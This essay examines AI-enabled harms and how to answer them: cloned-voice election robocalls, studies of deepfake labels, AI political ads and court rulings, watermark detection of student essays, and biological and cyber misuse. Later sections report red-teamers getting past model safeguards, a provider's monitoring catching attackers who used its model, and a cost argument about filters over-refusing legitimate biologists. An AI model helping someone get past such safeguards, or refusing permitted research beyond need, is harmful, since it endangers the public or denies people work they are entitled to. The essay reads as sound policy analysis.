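### The New Hampshire robocalls

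In the best-documented case of a cloned voice, thousands of voters received an automated call that sounded like President Biden two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Prosecutors said it suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former leader of the state's Democratic Party.

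Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. He had paid a magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording, which Carpenter said took him less than 20 minutes.

Tracing worked well. Within days, the voice-security company Pindrop had analysed the recording and concluded that software from the company ElevenLabs had probably produced it, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Investigators meanwhile followed telephone companies' records back to the businesses that had sent the calls. Kramer's name became public after Carpenter told his story to NBC News, and Kramer then admitted what he had done. All this took about five weeks, which is fast for an investigation but far too slow for a primary two days away. (Biden won easily anyway. Nobody knows how many people the calls kept at home.)

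Punishing Kramer was harder than finding him. Fortune (2024) reported that he faced more than two dozen criminal charges and a proposed fine of $6 million from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. The FCC confirmed the fine in September 2024 under a law against falsifying caller ID, so the penalty didn't depend on his use of AI. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it.

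The civic group League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer and three companies involved in the calls. They relied on the Voting Rights Act, New Hampshire's election laws and a law on automated calls. All three companies settled, as the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records. One of them, Lingo Telecom, had already agreed to pay the FCC $1 million. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him, according to the League of Women Voters.

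The offender was easy to trace after confessing in public, but a jury still voted to acquit. The companies were easier to deal with because they had money and a business to protect, as Shavell's model would predict. Regulators also made repetition harder for everyone. After the primary, the FCC outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices, according to the Free Speech Project at Georgetown University. A telephone company can act on that rule without knowing who made a recording.

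### What AI labels do to belief

People who receive robocalls can't check them for a mark showing that they were made with AI, but a social network has time to detect such a mark in a post and label the post. How much the label helps depends on how viewers respond to it.

Labeling AI-generated images somewhat reduces belief in the claims they accompany. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues report two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw posts with misleading AI-made pictures that had circulated online. In the first, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. The label "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had made the picture and that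 it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. "AI-Generated" alone had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

This is a problem for laws that require AI output to be marked, because a watermark can support only the weaker label. A detector can show that an AI system made a picture, but someone has to check the facts before calling the picture misleading.

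Labels have even less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four unfamiliar policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI-written changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two points in either direction. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, but it gave them little reason to reject an argument they found convincing.

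Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found something similar in a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read a news-style article about giving everyone a basic income. Attributing it to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not measurably change support for the policy.

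Many viewers are influenced by a deepfake even when they know it is fake. They ought to ignore it, because a deepfake, unlike an argument, is presented as evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake in which a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86% of viewers judged him guilty because of the video. When viewers were specifically warned beforehand that it was a deepfake, 47% did. In another experiment, with a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, the share fell from 88% to 56%.

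So a warning can prevent much of the deception and still leave about half of viewers relying on the fake. In the first of the three experiments, 54% of those who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. The groups were small, mostly 35 to 75 people, and the official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story. Poor memory is unlikely to explain the finding, because participants in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) accurately remembered which statements came from labelled deepfakes.

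Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge news posts that made true or false claims and had human-made or AI-made pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI pictures, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. This supports Germani and Spitale's concern that readers take a label about origin as a judgement about truth.

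A false warning can also discredit a genuine recording. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a real video of the official's confession, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. Once people know about deepfakes, a politician caught on camera can claim that the video is one, an advantage Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend".

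Correcting a fake video may not repair a politician's reputation. PsyPost describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos but did not reverse the damage to how they felt about the politicians in them. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, but that is much less reassuring when a video appears three days before an election.

### The 2026 midterms

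In the American midterm elections of November 2026, much of the deceptive material came from people who were not trying to hide. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Campaigns and political groups had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the final total at $187 million and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

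The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that more than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose the use of AI. The true share is probably higher, because the project found some of the videos by searching for AI disclaimers, which finds only ads that disclose. It found others by following news reports and looking for AI visuals in the ads it tracks, so it would miss an undisclosed ad that neither looked artificial nor attracted a reporter's attention. However, the count includes harmless uses that don't deceive anyone in an important way, such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage.

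Some uses were harmful. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender. PolitiFact describes other fabricated Talarico ads from the group Citizens for Sanity, which did not answer the outlet's questions.

These ads could be traced without a watermark. Paxton posted his under his own name, and American political ads generally have to include the name of whoever paid for them, although a group named this way may still conceal its donors. But there was no sanction for them. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that there is no federal requirement to disclose AI in political ads and that only 30 states require a disclaimer of some kind. In a survey that Greenwood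 cites, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said, but to punish such an ad themselves, they would have to know that it was fake and care more about that than about the party they support.

State enforcement can also come late. Oregon's election officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, broke the state's disclosure law with a series of AI videos. He had already lost his primary when OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported on the case in July.

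Some of these videos could have been prevented. OpenAI said that in the month before the 2024 election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates. Many of those requests must have been for jokes and cartoons, which a filter can't reliably distinguish from attempts to deceive. In March 2025 the company relaxed its rules to allow pictures of adult public figures, who can ask to be excluded. Even with strict rules, a campaign with millions to spend could still make such videos by hiring an effects studio.

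### Court rulings on election deepfakes

More than 30 states now regulate AI-generated media in political advertising, mostly by requiring disclaimers, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Some states ban deceptive fakes outright, and those bans have had trouble in court.

California's law on election deepfakes was the most ambitious. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with a clone of her voice. The state then passed the law, which let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed in the 120 days before a vote. It allowed parody if it carried a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls said the label would fill his whole screen. A federal judge, John Mendez, suspended most of the law in October 2024, and in August 2025 he struck it down as a violation of free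 speech. He had accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections but considered the law far too broad a response.

Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content. States can't override the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, and Mendez based this decision on that law rather than on free speech.

Minnesota makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but only because Kohls, one of the challengers, had made parody videos that the law did not cover, and the state legislator who joined him had waited too long. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that such a ban is constitutional.

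These cases fit the earlier argument for narrow rules. A law against lying to voters about when or where they can vote has a good chance of surviving a court challenge, because hardly any satire depends on such lies. A law against making an opponent look foolish is less likely to survive, because it would also cover much political comedy. Disclosure rules are in between. Courts accept many of them, but California's oversized label shows that a compulsory disclaimer can be intrusive enough to work like a ban.

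In the Minnesota case, the state's expert on misinformation used ChatGPT while drafting his statement. The statement cited articles that do not exist, and the judge excluded it.

### Undisclosed AI writing

A text watermark is most useful to somebody like that judge, or a teacher or editor. She receives the text directly from a person whose name she knows and can check it before she grades or publishes it. If she finds the mark, she can ask that person about it without needing a user log or a court order. Essays and articles are also usually long enough for a detector, unlike most emails, and they have not passed through a social network.

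Prevention won't work against cheating on essays, because a request for 800 words on the causes of the First World War looks the same from a student as from a teacher preparing a lesson. Most people who ask for text are also allowed to use it.

In 2025 the magazine WIRED published an article by a freelancer who appears not to have existed. *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025) explains that an editor grew suspicious when the writer could not supply ordinary payment details. Two commercial AI detectors then rated the article as likely human-written. A watermark might have exposed the article earlier if the AI system had added one and the fraudster had not paraphrased the text. The magazine could undo most of the damage by retracting the article.

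Falsely accusing a student does more harm. In 2023 Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by the software company Turnitin, partly because of the number of false positives it could produce. At the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people learning English. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI.

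Those detectors judged style. A watermark detector should treat second-language writers more fairly, because a person's own word choices are unrelated to the secret key, however simple the vocabulary. It can still flag a writer who had a chatbot translate or polish her own work, which the rules may allow.

Even rare false flags add up over a degree. If a student submits 40 honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the chance that it flags at least one of hers is 33%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 4%. If the university acted only after two flags, the 33% chance would fall to 6%, but a student who cheated once would also go unpunished.

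An accusation of misconduct can harm a student even if she is later cleared. In 2025 Australia's ABC News reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded almost 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believed had lost her a job. The university has since stopped using its AI detector.

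A positive result is therefore a reason to talk with the student, who can show her drafts and explain her argument. Somebody who wrote the essay can usually do that easily. If she can't, the teacher has better evidence than any detector provides.

### Dangerous help in biology and computing

The most harmful output of an AI system may be instructions that only the user sees. Someone who wants to release a dangerous germ has no reason to publish the chatbot's answers. The watermark stays in the text on his screen, and the harm comes from what he does in a laboratory, so his victims have no text to check. Computer attacks are similar, and code also leaves little room for a watermark and is exempt from the EU's marking requirement.

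User logs are more relevant, but they help only if the provider notices the warning signs before the attack. Tracing afterwards can be very slow. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, a government scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Cyberattacks can pose the same problem. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The United States blamed North Korea that December and charged a North Korean programmer the next year, but has not been able to arrest him.

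Punishment is also less effective when the harm is enormous. Someone who causes a billion dollars of damage can pay for hardly any of it, and someone who expects to die in the attack has no reason to fear a prison sentence. If the weapon is an infectious disease, the damage keeps growing after the attacker is caught. Nearly everything in Shavell's argument favours prevention in these cases.

How much AI helps a would-be attacker is still uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research organisation Active Site (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI assistance, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, though the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent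 biologists, but late-2026 models are far more capable, and a trained biologist might benefit more than a beginner.

### How well current safeguards work

Providers protect their strongest models with filters trained to recognise dangerous biology and chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that needs much less computing power than the earlier filters tested by Sharma and colleagues. A small monitor checks the model's internal activity as it answers and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a lower rate than the first version's. In 1,700 hours of testing, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

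The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the work had become much harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Needing that long stops nearly all casual users and some serious ones. It also gives the provider more time to notice the attempt and suspend the account.

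Monitoring can interrupt computer attacks while they are under way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned the targets, but the attackers had already succeeded in a few cases. This form of accountability lets a provider act without waiting for a victim to complain, though it requires the provider to watch what its customers are doing.

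The UK AI Security Institute's newest result shows how much now depends on these safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had no weakness planted for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

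The institute had switched the safeguards off, so the test measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Even so, almost any criminal who can get an unprotected model could afford a $168 attack.

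Open-weight models make that a question of time. If they stay as far behind closed models as Epoch AI estimated for cybersecurity in October, one could match GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities in the first half of 2027.

Prevention can be more durable for open models when the danger is biological. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model lost little general ability, and it still lacked the dangerous knowledge after they retrained it on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. Filtering the data held up far better than refusal training. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The approach also suits computing less well, because attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

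### The cost to legitimate researchers

Even when a filter refuses only 0.05% of requests, the refusals fall mainly on people who work near the forbidden subjects, as they do with nudity filters. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, including 100,000 from biologists studying infectious disease. The filter refuses 50,000 requests in total. If four fifths of those refusals go to the biologists, they lose 40% of their requests, while other users lose about 0.01% of theirs.

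Some of that lost work would have protected people. A vaccine researcher has to ask how a virus infects cells, and a security consultant has to confirm that a flaw is real before anyone will repair it. Refusing them may leave the public less safe, particularly if attackers are using an open-weight model with no filter. Trusted access reduces this problem by giving vetted users looser safeguards, but it favours people whose employers can vouch for them. A graduate student in a small laboratory or an independent security researcher may have to wait for access or work without it.

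Filtering to prevent mass harm is probably justified, even though it slows legitimate research. If a filter takes up a million hours of researchers' time a year and lowers the annual chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000, it saves an average of 100 lives a year, or one for every 10,000 hours lost. However, nobody can measure how much a filter lowers that chance, and a provider that blocks every request related to biology will never learn how many useful discoveries it has delayed.

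The table sets these harms beside sexual images, for which refusals by mainstream systems have the best evidence.

| Harm | Prevention | Accountability after the fact | Can anyone undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people and of children | Strong against casual users; weak against private open-weight models | A mark helps little; punishment works mainly when the victim knows the offender or police find him another way | Rarely; platforms can remove copies |
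| Cloned-voice fraud | Services can check the speaker's consent but can't recognise a scam from the script | Victims check no mark during the call; phone and bank records are more useful than watermarks | Sometimes, if a bank freezes the money quickly |
| Political deception | Filters also block satire; broad bans fail in court | Sponsors are often known, but sanctions are weak or late; labels reduce belief only partly | Partly, if there is time before the vote |
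| Undisclosed AI writing | Practically impossible, because most such requests are legitimate | A teacher or editor can check a watermark and question the writer | Usually; a false accusation can be harder to repair |
| Help with biological weapons | Essential; current filters stop most attempts but not every expert | Marks are irrelevant; logs help only if somebody acts before the attack | No |
| Help with computer attacks | Valuable, but it also hinders defenders and lasts only until open-weight models catch up | Marks are irrelevant; monitoring can interrupt an attack, and many attackers are abroad | Partly; companies can restore systems but can't recall stolen data |
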